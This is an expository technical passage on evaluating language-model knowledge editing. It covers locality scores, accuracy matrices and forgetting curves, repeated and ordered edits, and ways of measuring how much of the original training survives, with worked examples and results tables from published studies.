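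Results were better on CounterFact, where the model agreed with 51% of the reference answers and exact match accepted 35.7% of those. Candidate comparison scored 97.6% where the model agreed and 81.2% where it did not, so a model can evidently rank the right answer above one particular wrong answer without being able to produce it.

### Comparing the edited model with its former self

Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the reference answer and comparing the two models' predictions directly. Let $p_0(v)$ be the probability that the unedited model gives to token $v$ as the first token of its reply to a locality question $q$, and let $p_t(v)$ be the edited model's probability for the same token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

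$$D_{\text{KL}}(q) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit, which makes a single value hard to interpret. Top-$k$ overlap is easier to read. If $S_k(q, \theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable first tokens under parameters $\theta$, then

$$\text{Overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q, \theta_0) \cap S_k(q, \theta_t)|}{k}.$$

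Suppose the five most probable first tokens for Mike's employer were "Illinois", "Mike", "He", "The" and "Chicago", and after the edit they are "Massachusetts", "Mike", "He", "The" and "MIT". Three of the five remain, so top-5 overlap is 60%. Top-1 overlap measures only whether the most probable token stays the same.

To find out which scores respond to damage, the experimenters varied how strongly MEMIT protects existing knowledge. MEMIT chooses a change $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ that minimises

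$$\sum_{i} \|(W + \Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \|\Delta k_j\|^2,$$

where the first sum covers the edits, each with a key $k_i$ and a wanted value $m_i$, and the second covers a large sample of keys for other knowledge. The preservation weight $\lambda$ sets the price of disturbing that sample. Its usual value is 15,000. Liu and colleagues varied it from 150 to 1.5 million, a range of four orders of magnitude, and made 2,000 edits in a single batch each time. They avoided sequential editing because each step would also have shifted the keys. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

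| Preservation weight $\lambda$ | CounterFact: candidate comparison | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: teacher-forced accuracy | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

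Candidate comparison changed by less than three points on CounterFact, while top-1 overlap fell by 26. On zsRE, the unedited model had the lowest teacher-forced accuracy of all, so anyone relying on this metric would conclude that editing had improved locality. One plausible reason is that 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer briefly, which brought its replies closer to the dataset's format.

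The paper summarises the sweep with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It reports 0.60 for teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE and 0.73 for exact match, but the calculation ignores the sign. The published scores show that both measures mostly rose as the disturbance grew, so much of their agreement with the preservation weight was in the wrong direction.

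The case against candidate comparison is weaker. On CounterFact it ranked the settings almost correctly, with a $\tau$ of 0.87, and its weakness was the narrow range of its scores. How narrow the range was depended on the model. Over the same sweep, the score fell from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL and from 85.8% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The choice of score also changes which editor looks best. Among ten editors tested on Llama 3 and zsRE, AdaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method, had the highest teacher-forced locality at 48.0%, almost ten points above the unedited model. But its top-1 overlap, the share of questions on which it kept the same most probable first token, was 13.8%. RLEdit's teacher-forced score was 36.7%, two points below the unedited model's, but its top-1 overlap was under 2%. AlphaEdit scored two points higher than MEMIT under teacher forcing but 13 points lower on top-1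 overlap.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether each score ranked the ten editors in a similar order on both datasets. The average $\tau$ was about 0.10 for the usual locality scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and top-$k$ overlap. The lower figure slightly exaggerates the problem because it averages 0.28 for exact match with −0.09 for a comparison between two different rules, candidate comparison on CounterFact and teacher-forced accuracy on zsRE. Several of the editors are also closely related to MEMIT and have scores that differ by tenths of a point, so small fluctuations can reorder them. Still, exact match was the same rule on both datasets, and its 0.28 is far below 0.82.

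The paper states two limits of the new measures. Both measures use only the model's prediction at the last token of the prompt, so they miss changes later in the answer. The sweep also treats the strength of MEMIT's penalty as a stand-in for true preservation, although the penalty does not fully determine how much knowledge survives. A score that closely follows the penalty therefore detects disturbance, which may or may not include lost facts.

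The first limit matters most on zsRE, where the prompts are full questions and the first token of the answer often depends on phrasing. Park and colleagues found that Llama 3 began 4,902 of its zsRE answers with "the" and 388 with "he". If a model answered "He works at the Illinois Institute of Technology" before an edit and "Illinois Institute of Technology" after it, its top-1 overlap for that question drops to zero although it has forgotten nothing. This may partly explain why overlap fell so much further on zsRE than on CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished sentences that the answer completes.

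### Testing only facts the model already knew

Another remedy is to keep the reference answers but drop the questions where the unedited model disagrees with them. For CounterFact, Park and colleagues kept only the facts for which the model generated the correct answer before editing. The unedited model then scores 0% for edit success and generalisation and 100% for locality, so any loss of locality means the model has stopped giving an answer it gave before editing.

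The filter fails on zsRE, where only 144 of 19,086 records passed it for Llama 3, mostly because the model answers in sentences. When asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, a model may begin by repeating the airline's name, while the dataset's answer is only "Beijing Nanyuan Airport". The experimenters therefore used the unedited model's reply as the reference for zsRE and checked whether its first one to four tokens stayed the same after 1,000 edits.

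Those results show that checking only the first token can miss many changes. After editing with AlphaEdit, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, kept the first token of its reply on 94.4% of the questions but the first four tokens on only 41.6%. For Llama 3, the figures were 31.2% and 18.3%. Requiring a longer match catches changes later in the reply, but it also counts more harmless rewordings as changes, so the lower figures overstate the loss of knowledge by an unknown amount.

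Filtering also narrows what edit success measures. In Park and colleagues' version of CounterFact, every edit replaces a fact that the model could already state in the dataset's wording. The results may not carry over to facts the model never learned, such as the employer of someone who became known after its training. Yang and colleagues did the opposite on QAEdit and edited only questions that the model got wrong, which is closer to what a developer does when correcting errors. Each filter also keeps different questions for different models, so a gap between two models' scores may come from the difference in questions.

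## Tracking earlier edits as new ones are made

Edit retention at the end of a run shows how many earlier edits the model still gets right, but not what happened to the rest. Some may have failed within ten edits, some after hundreds, and some may never have worked. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to query the model about the same edits repeatedly during the run and record every result.

### The accuracy matrix

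Continual learning already has a record of this kind. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in turn and tested them on all 20 after each one. In model editing, each edit takes the place of a task. Entry $R_{i,j}$ of the accuracy matrix is the score on the prompt of edit $j$ after edit $i$:

$$R_{i,j} = m\big(f_{\theta_i}(x_j),\, y_j\big).$$

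Each row is a moment in the sequence, and each column follows one edit. Suppose a developer makes four edits, starting with Helen Marsh's move to Calder Rail, and tests the model after every one:

| | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After edit 1 | 1 | | | |
| After edit 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| After edit 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| After edit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The blank cells stand for questions about edits not yet made. Filling them in would show which new answers the model already gave before the edit.

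The diagonal gives an edit success of 1.0 because every edit worked when the developer made it. The average of the bottom row, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call average accuracy (ACC), is 0.5. It includes edit 4, which no later edit could have damaged. Excluding edit 4, the bottom row averages 0.33, which is the final edit retention.

Backward transfer (BWT) compares each earlier edit's final score with its score when it was new:

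$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}\big).$$

Here the value is $(-1 - 1 + 0)/3 = -0.67$. A negative value means that later edits harmed earlier ones on balance, and a positive value means that they helped.

Backward transfer says nothing about how well the edits worked to begin with. An editor that never changes an answer has nothing to lose and scores a perfect zero. The definitions tie the three quantities together:

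$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{j,j} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

In the four-edit run, this is $1.0 - 0.75 \times 0.67 = 0.5$. The same identity explains how EWC could forget more than plain training yet finish with higher average accuracy in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on rotated handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, EWC had a backward transfer of −0.19 and a final average accuracy of 0.55, compared with −0.08 and 0.53 for plain training. These figures imply that accuracy on each task when it was new averaged about 0.73 for EWC and only about 0.61 for plain training, so EWC had more accuracy to lose.

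Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between the first test and the last. Their forgetting measure starts from the best earlier score instead. For edit $j$ after edit $k$, it is

$$F_{k,j} = \max_{i<k} R_{i,j} - R_{k,j},$$

averaged over the edits before $k$. In their example, accuracy on a task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. The forgetting measure gives 0.3, while backward transfer records a loss of only 0.2. In the four-edit run the two agree, at 0.67 and −0.67, because no edit ever improved after its first test.

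Backward transfer and forgetting can differ sharply for a single edit. Suppose an edit fails at first, starts working when the developer edits a rewording of the same question, and then fails again. Backward transfer is 0, but forgetting is 1 because it uses the maximum earlier score. Using the maximum also makes forgetting depend on how often the edit is tested. If answers flicker between right and wrong, more frequent testing makes a lucky success more likely to be recorded, which raises measured forgetting.

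Chaudhry and colleagues measure a failure to learn as intransigence, which is a reference model's accuracy on a new task minus the accuracy of the model under test. The reference is trained at once on all the data seen so far. For editing, a reference that takes less compute would be a fresh copy of the original model given the same edit. If the edit works there but fails as the 800th edit in a sequence, the editor has lost some of its ability to edit.

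*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports an accuracy matrix for five sequential edits. Accuracy on the first edit fell from 55.0% to 53.5% by the end, and the other earlier edits lost between 0.5 and 1.5 points, which gives a backward transfer of −1.1 points. The paper concludes that editing is robust even in sequence, but five edits are too few to support that. Accuracy on each edit fell by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points for every later one, and if that rate continued, an edit starting at 55% would reach zero within about 150 further edits. Accuracy measured right after each edit averaged only 54%, so failure to learn the edits reduced final accuracy far more than forgetting did.

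### Keeping only part of the matrix

Testing every edit so far after each new one takes $T(T+1)/2$ questions for a run of $T$ edits, or 500,500 for 1,000 edits. Most experimenters run fewer tests. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) edits in batches and tests the current batch and all earlier ones after each step, so each column represents a whole batch. *SAKE* (2025), which edits models that answer questions about sound, tracks each edit through at most five later ones. Even over that short span, most of the editing methods it tested lost much of their edit success and generalisation, while locality declined less.

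The option that requires the least testing is to score the edits only in the final model. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this, comparing the earliest quarter of the edits with the latest. With the fine-tuning editors, recent edits scored considerably higher than early ones, which suggests forgetting. WISE scored about equally badly on both, and the paper attributes this to interference among accumulated edits rather than forgetting. But the final scores alone can't rule out that WISE learned the edits and lost them almost immediately. They can also hide some forgetting if an editor gets worse at editing during the run, because lower scores on recent edits would narrow the gap between old and new. Resolving either question requires also testing each edit right after it is made.

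Wang and colleagues track the first 500 edits through runs of up to 20,000. This can reveal differences between editors that look equal on average. After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the mean of efficacy and generalization was 80.5% for RLEdit and 81.0% for HiEdit. On the first 500 edits, RLEdit scored 70.7% and HiEdit 75.2%. AlphaEdit retained few CounterFact edits, and nearly all of them were recent. Under strict marking, its mean was about 8% over the whole run but 1.6% on the first 500 edits, almost the same as the unedited model's 1.35%.

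### Forgetting curves

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, rearrange the matrix by age, meaning the number of edits made since the one in question. The forgetting curve $\mathcal{F}(\Delta)$ is the average of all entries with age $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{F}(\Delta) = \text{average of } R_{i,j} \text{ over all tested pairs with } i - j = \Delta.$$

In the four-edit run, all four results at age 0 are correct, and so are all three at age 1. Both results at age 2 are wrong, as is the only one at age 3. The curve is therefore 1, 1, 0, 0. Gu and colleagues summarise the matrix and its curve with five scores:

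| Score | Calculation | Four-edit run |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (Ret) | Share of earlier edits still correct at each check, averaged over the checks | (1 + 0.5 + 0.33)/3 = 0.61 |
| Half-life | Age at which the curve first falls to half its starting value | 1.5 |
| Area under the curve (AUF) | Mean of the curve over all ages | 0.5 |
| Decay | Average drop from one age to the next | 0.33 |
| Temporal consistency (TC) | Share of correct answers that are still correct at the next check | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 |

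The half-life is 1.5, the age at which a straight line between the curve's values at age 1 (1) and age 2 (0) crosses 0.5. For temporal consistency, five correct answers have a later check, two each for edits 1 and 2 and one for edit 3. Two of the five are wrong at the next check. Ret leaves out the check after edit 1 because there are no earlier edits to test.

The benchmark makes 500 edits in a row and, after every tenth edit, retests all the edits made so far. Each run produces 50 rows of results, with 12,750 results in total. Gu and colleagues ran MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They stopped at 500 edits because most combinations of method and model deteriorated badly beyond that point in preliminary runs.

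One version of the test uses questions about the ages of invented people. An edit might change Mike Rivera's age from 73 to 60. The other uses four-option multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, such as which user has discussed AI in space missions. These are some of the results for the age questions. "Rewording gap" is accuracy on reworded questions minus accuracy on the original ones.

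| Model | Editor | Edit success | Ret | Half-life | AUF | TC | Rewording gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.979 | >500 | 0.974 | 0.962 | −0.930 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | MEMIT | 0.12 | 0.034 | 6 | 0.003 | 0.988 | −0.022 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.92 | 0.885 | 452 | 0.804 | 0.792 | −0.559 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | MEMIT | 0.20 | 0.059 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.986 | −0.042 |
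| Llama-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 0.56 | 0.275 | 39 | 0.076 | 0.868 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3 8B | WISE | 0.02 | 0.036 | 52 | 0.035 | 0.927 | 0.010 |

AlphaEdit on DeepSeek-R1 kept almost 98% of its past edits, the best retention in the benchmark. But when questions were reworded, for example from "How old is Benjamin White?" to "What is Benjamin White's age?", accuracy fell by 93 points, to around 5%. The model had mostly retained a response to one wording. WISE's accuracy barely changed on reworded questions, but this isn't evidence of good generalisation, because it got only 3.6% of past edits correct with the original wording.

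### How the curve scores mislead

MEMIT scores higher than AlphaEdit on temporal consistency for both models where the table includes both methods, although MEMIT retained almost nothing. The score is computed only over answers that are correct at some check, and Gu and colleagues attribute MEMIT's high values to predictions that had stopped changing. For example, a ruined model that answers "41" to every question is consistently correct about the age of anyone who is 41.

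The score also leaves out edits that are lost before their first check, because no check ever finds them correct. It depends on the spacing of the checks too. If the developer in the four-edit run had tested only after edits 2 and 4, both answers that were correct after edit 2 would have been wrong after edit 4, and temporal consistency would have been 0 instead of 0.6.

Half-life can be similarly misleading when a curve starts low. On Llama-3, WISE has a longer half-life than AlphaEdit (52 edits compared with 39), but WISE's curve starts at 0.02.

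That 0.02 is one correct answer out of 50. The checks come every ten edits, so edit success covers only the 50 edits (10, 20, 30 and so on) that are tested right after being made. The standard error for AlphaEdit's 0.56 on Llama-3 is about 0.07, so differences of a few hundredths between editors mean very little.

Ret and AUF both average the success of earlier edits, but they weight old edits differently. Ret gives every check equal weight, including early checks that contain only recent edits, while AUF gives every age equal weight. With this design, ages below 100 make up about 51% of Ret and 20% of AUF, while ages of 400 and above make up about 2% of Ret and 20% of AUF. AlphaEdit's edits to Llama-3 lasted for a few dozen further edits and then mostly vanished, so it scores 0.275 on Ret but 0.076 on AUF. AUF is the better guide to long-term survival, but its oldest fifth depends on only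 550 of the 12,750 results, all from the first 100 edits.

Decay is the least reliable of the five. When the drops between neighbouring ages are added up, everything cancels except the two ends of the curve:

$$\text{Decay} = \frac{\mathcal{F}(0) - \mathcal{F}(499)}{499}.$$

Only one result in the matrix has an age of 499, the answer to edit 1 after edit 500. On the multiple-choice questions, three runs had negative Decay, which Gu and colleagues read as a sign that accuracy can rise overall as edits age. All three values match what the formula gives when the answer to edit 1 is correct at the end. For UltraEdit on Qwen-2.5, that is $(0.74 - 1)/499 \approx -0.0005$. Yet the same three runs had half-lives between 315 and 458 edits, so their accuracy had at some point dropped to half its starting level.

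Guessing also raises scores on the multiple-choice questions, because a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. WISE's Ret on Llama-3 rises from 0.036 on the questions about ages to 0.276 on the multiple-choice ones. Correcting for guessing reduces the 0.276 to $(0.276 - 0.25)/0.75 \approx 0.035$, so WISE did no better than on the questions about ages. UltraEdit's improvement on the same model, from 0.032 to 0.557, is too large for guessing to explain.

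### Facts edited more than once

Everything so far assumes that an edit's answer should last. If Helen Marsh leaves Calder Rail for Tarn Shipping at edit 600, the tester should give edit 600 its own column, end the column for edit 1, and record any wrong answer the model gives. "Calder Rail" would mean that the model still gives the answer from edit 1, and "Norfield Bank" would mean that it has returned to the answer from its original training.

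*OneEdit* (2024) describes how fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT leave traces of earlier edits when a developer changes the same fact repeatedly, so that the model holds several conflicting versions. In *FAME* (2024), just two edits to the same fact substantially lowered accuracy for every method except the paper's own, which keeps facts in a structured database and can replace the old entry. Methods that store facts outside the weights can still have this problem, because the old entry conflicts with the new one if nobody removes it.

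The conflict is harder to spot when the two edits have different subjects. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques and the next gives Jacques a different wife. The model should then stop naming Jacques as Marie's husband, but it may not. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) describes two scores for such cases. Conflict Score is the share of cases in which the newer fact is more probable than the older one, and Conflict Magnitude estimates how far the older fact's probability has fallen. Conflict Magnitude is useful because the older fact can be less probable than the newer one but still probable enough for the model to produce it later.

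*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an answer overwritten by one round of edits came back after a second round. The researchers trained models first on CounterFact edits and then on a different set of edits. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, the old answer came back in 11.5% of cases on Llama-3.1 8B and 17.1% on Qwen-3 4B. The paper's own method, CoRSA, which also trains the model to prefer the new answer over the old one, reduced these figures to 3.7% and 7.7%.

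Their analysis suggests recording more than right and wrong. The margin of an edit is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one:

$$m = \log p(y_{\text{new}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{old}} \mid x).$$

The old answer overtakes the new one when later training pushes the margin below zero. If the margin starts at $\gamma$ and later updates change the trained parameters by $\delta$, the new margin is at least

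$$\gamma + \nabla m \cdot \delta - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla m$ is the slope of the margin and $\kappa$ limits how sharply that slope can change nearby. Two edits can both score 1 in the accuracy matrix while one has a large margin and the other is about to fail. A column of margins would show the second one weakening in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested facts that change several times, such as who is Amazon's chief executive. On Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA scored 97.5% for learning the latest changes and 55.3% for forgetting stored facts that the update did not concern, where lower is better. CoRSA scored 98.0% and 27.5%. The two methods would have looked nearly equal if the evaluation had covered only the newest answers.

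A new edit should replace the older answer only for questions about the present. The model should still answer "Calder Rail" when asked "Where did Helen Marsh work before Tarn Shipping?" *RAG or Learning?* (2026) used successive WISE edits to teach a model who the world's richest person was at different times. The edited model gave the most recent name whatever date the question specified. For a dated fact, evaluators should therefore keep filling in the column for the earlier edit, with the date in the prompt.

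### The order of the edits

Whether an edit lasts depends on which edits follow it as well as how many. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences where the two subjects differed. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, another locate-then-edit method, the first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. A list of edits sorted by person would therefore produce a different forgetting curve from the same list in random order.

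*LEMoE* (2024) tested whether the order of edits affects performance. It used an editor that sends each input to one of several added modules, and made the same 100 or 1,000 edits in ten batches, changing only the order. Performance varied by more than 20 points.

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by difficulty, measured by the size of the change MEMIT would make for each. Their score combines edit success, generalisation and locality, all judged by comparing candidate answers, so a ruined model still scores about 50.

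| Editor | Edits made | Original order | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 52.9 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 50.4 |

Each editor collapsed whatever the order of the edits, but the order determined when. In an evaluation that stopped at 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit could appear sound or ruined depending on how the edits were sorted. The paper's proposed remedy, rescaling each edit to a fixed size, reduced AlphaEdit's spread across orderings at 1,500 edits from 28 points to 3.

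The order of edits can also affect facts that no edit mentions, which are part of upstream knowledge. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from small models in both orders. In one model, a fact about the Colosseum had a negative log-probability of 0.85 (a probability of about 43%) after one order and 6.50 (about 0.15%) after the other.

A single run cannot separate the effect of an edit's age from the effect of the particular fact edited. Its oldest results always come from the same few edits, and if those happen to be easy, the forgetting curve will flatten or even rise at the far end. Repeating the run with several shuffled orders puts different facts in the oldest positions, and the spread between runs shows how large a difference between editors must be to exceed the variation caused by edit order.

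## Measuring what survives of the original training

The accuracy matrix tracks only the edited facts. Upstream retention covers the rest of the model's knowledge, which is far too large to test in full, so the result depends on which questions are in the fixed set $U$. A tester can choose these questions better by knowing more about the model's training.

### When the training data is known

Retention is easiest to measure in a small model with one job. Hartvigsen and colleagues knew their court classifier had learned from rulings between 1946 and 1982, so they could test it on rulings from the years that followed. If the score falls, the model has become worse at the work it was built for. But such a test covers only the last stage of training. Their T5 was pretrained on a huge collection of web text before it learned to answer questions, and its score on Natural Questions is a poor measure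 of what remains from that pretraining.

In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained a T5 with 737 million parameters on recent news and wanted to know which older facts it lost. They also knew the model's original training text, but it was too large to test directly. They instead built a test of 17,474 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Dante was born in ___", limited to 28 relations whose facts do not change. Recent news cannot change where Dante was born, so a new wrong answer counts as a loss. A question about Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 would also work, but one about his current club would not, because the news might have changed the right answer.

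### Perplexity as an early warning

Developers rarely publish the training data of large models, so testers use substitutes. One is ordinary text, scored by perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model assigned the actual next token a probability of one in ten on average, using the geometric mean over the text. Perplexity is easy to compute because it needs no questions or reference answers, but values are comparable only on the same text. For example, GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of about 16 on Hartvigsen and colleagues' web sample and 68 on another set of English sentences.

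In their 2024 study of the butterfly effect in model editing, Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a warning of collapse. Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so they assembled 10,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, with subsets of 1,000 and 50 for quick checks. To test the idea, they damaged three models through editing, producing 23 versions of each with perplexities from the original value up to about 50,000. Benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose. They then counted any perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. By this rule, single ROME edits from CounterFact caused GPT-2 XL to collapse in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 in 21.

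Locality had missed such failures. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was a perfect 1, but perplexity was 6,275, and the model scored 55% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. Another edit changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto. Locality was 0, but perplexity and the PIQA score were almost identical to those of the unedited model.

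Yang and colleagues meant perplexity to reveal drastic changes, not to measure ability finely. In their own results, it missed a large loss of ability. After 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, Llama 2's perplexity had risen from 37 to 100, still far below the threshold, and its PIQA score had slipped from 78% to 71%. But its accuracy had dropped from 18.6% to 1.2% on Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Yang and colleagues count this run among those that preserved the model's capabilities.

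Perplexity remains a standard check. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses the 50-sentence set to look for collapse. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports perplexity on Wikipedia text at five points in a sequence of edits, and it rises from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. The paper also reports results on six benchmarks, including coding and science questions.

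### What benchmarks cover

Benchmarks test abilities more directly than perplexity, but each covers a narrow range. MMLU, the most common choice, has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran four other benchmarks before and after sequential medical edits. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, TriviaQA tests factual recall, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The table gives scores before editing and after 100 edits with MEMIT.

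| Model | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 → 25.9 | 51.9 → 0.0 | 54.1 → 47.9 | 77.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 → 26.5 | 33.8 → 0.0 | 49.7 → 48.2 | 64.6 → 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.4 → 77.6 | 32.4 → 21.8 | 64.7 → 56.5 | 81.9 → 1.1 |

TruthfulQA scores barely changed even though the two Llama models had collapsed and were producing output such as random punctuation. Halfway through the run, the smaller Llama model scored higher on TruthfulQA than it had before editing. Qwen lost three points on HellaSwag, so that benchmark alone would not have shown that the model could no longer do arithmetic problems.

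Benchmarks on unrelated subjects can also miss damage in the edited field. After 100 medical edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen's scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K were slightly higher, while its accuracy on the medical part of MMLU had fallen by 28.3%. A question set for upstream retention should therefore cover both the edited field and unrelated ones, and some questions should require the model to write out an answer.

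### Counting the facts that were lost

Because gains can offset losses in an upstream score, a tester who wants to know how many facts were lost has to compare the answers one by one. Suppose the tester asks 1,000 questions before and after a run of edits:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

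Accuracy is 60% both times, but the model has lost 60 facts. Item-level forgetting is the share of previously right answers that have become wrong:

$$\text{Item-level forgetting} = \frac{\text{right before and wrong after}}{\text{right before}} = \frac{60}{600} = 10\%.$$

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting this way because learning one fact, such as the name of a US president, does not make up for forgetting another. They divide by all the questions instead, which would give 6% here, so percentages from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

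Gains and losses also cancel out in real models. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a Qwen model on medical questions and retested it on four other tasks. It got 3.56% of the items newly wrong and 3.61% newly right, for a net gain of 0.05 points. In another experiment, average accuracy on the four tasks fell by only two points, but the model lost about a tenth of its previously correct answers. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), further training raised overall scores even though 6.1% to 16% of the questions that the base model had answered correctly turned wrong.

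Those experiments trained models on whole tasks. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, came closer to editing by using LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B between one and 3,000 facts it did not know. They asked each of 21,036 questions with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sorted the facts into those the model always, sometimes or never got right. After training on ten new facts, facts moved to a worse category at a rate of 0.245 and to a better one at a rate of 0.021. Losses exceeded gains in almost every setting. A drop from ten correct answers to nine counts as a loss, so not every fact that moved to a worse category was forgotten.

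Chen and colleagues filtered the retention questions in their medical benchmark much as Park and colleagues filtered CounterFact, so retention starts at 100% and every point lost is item-level forgetting. On one of the benchmark's two datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's retention was 86.7% after single edits with AlphaEdit and 61.6% after single edits with ROME.

Part of such a drop may be luck. Suppose a model picks each token partly at random and answers a question correctly seven times out of ten. If it is right when the tester selects the questions, it still has a 30% chance of being wrong on the retest, even without an edit. Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting measure is also sensitive to luck, because it starts from the best earlier score. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) addresses this by sampling many answers to each question, splitting them at random, and using separate parts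 to choose the best result and to estimate its value. For a simple before-and-after test, running the unedited model twice shows how many answers change without an edit.

Multiple-choice questions add lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. If accuracy is $a_0$ before and $a_1$ after, the share of questions expected to turn from right to wrong by luck is

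$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1).$$

With four options, the table above gives $(0.4/3) \times 0.4 = 0.053$, so luck would account for 53 of the 60 losses. But the formula assumes that the model guesses afresh each time. If the model always gives its most probable answer, a lightly edited version will mostly repeat the earlier guesses, and subtracting 53 would remove real losses. Harmon and colleagues sampled the model's answers partly at random, which fits the assumption better.

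A change from a right answer to a wrong one also doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that some models put the answer inside computer code or gave a number where the test required a letter, and the marking program counted these formatting differences as forgetting.

### Facts forgotten for each fact gained

Some loss may be acceptable if the model learns enough in return. Jang and colleagues express the exchange as a ratio called FUAR (forgotten over updated plus acquired). For one round of training, let $F$, $U$ and $A$ be the scores on unchanging facts, changed facts and new facts, with subscript 0 for before and 1 for after:

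$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\max(0,\, F_0 - F_1)}{\max(0,\, U_1 - U_0) + \max(0,\, A_1 - A_0)}.$$

A value of 0 means no measured forgetting, and a value above 1 means that the model lost more than it gained. In one experiment, the T5 model trained on news from May to November 2020. Its score on unchanging facts fell from 24.17% to 9.68%, and its score on new facts rose from 8.69% to 20.60%. The experiment had no test of changed facts, so

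$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{24.17 - 9.68}{20.60 - 8.69} = \frac{14.49}{11.91} = 1.22.$$

With K-Adapter, which freezes the original parameters and trains added layers, the model reached the same 20.60% on new facts but kept 19.11% on the old ones. Its FUAR was 0.42.

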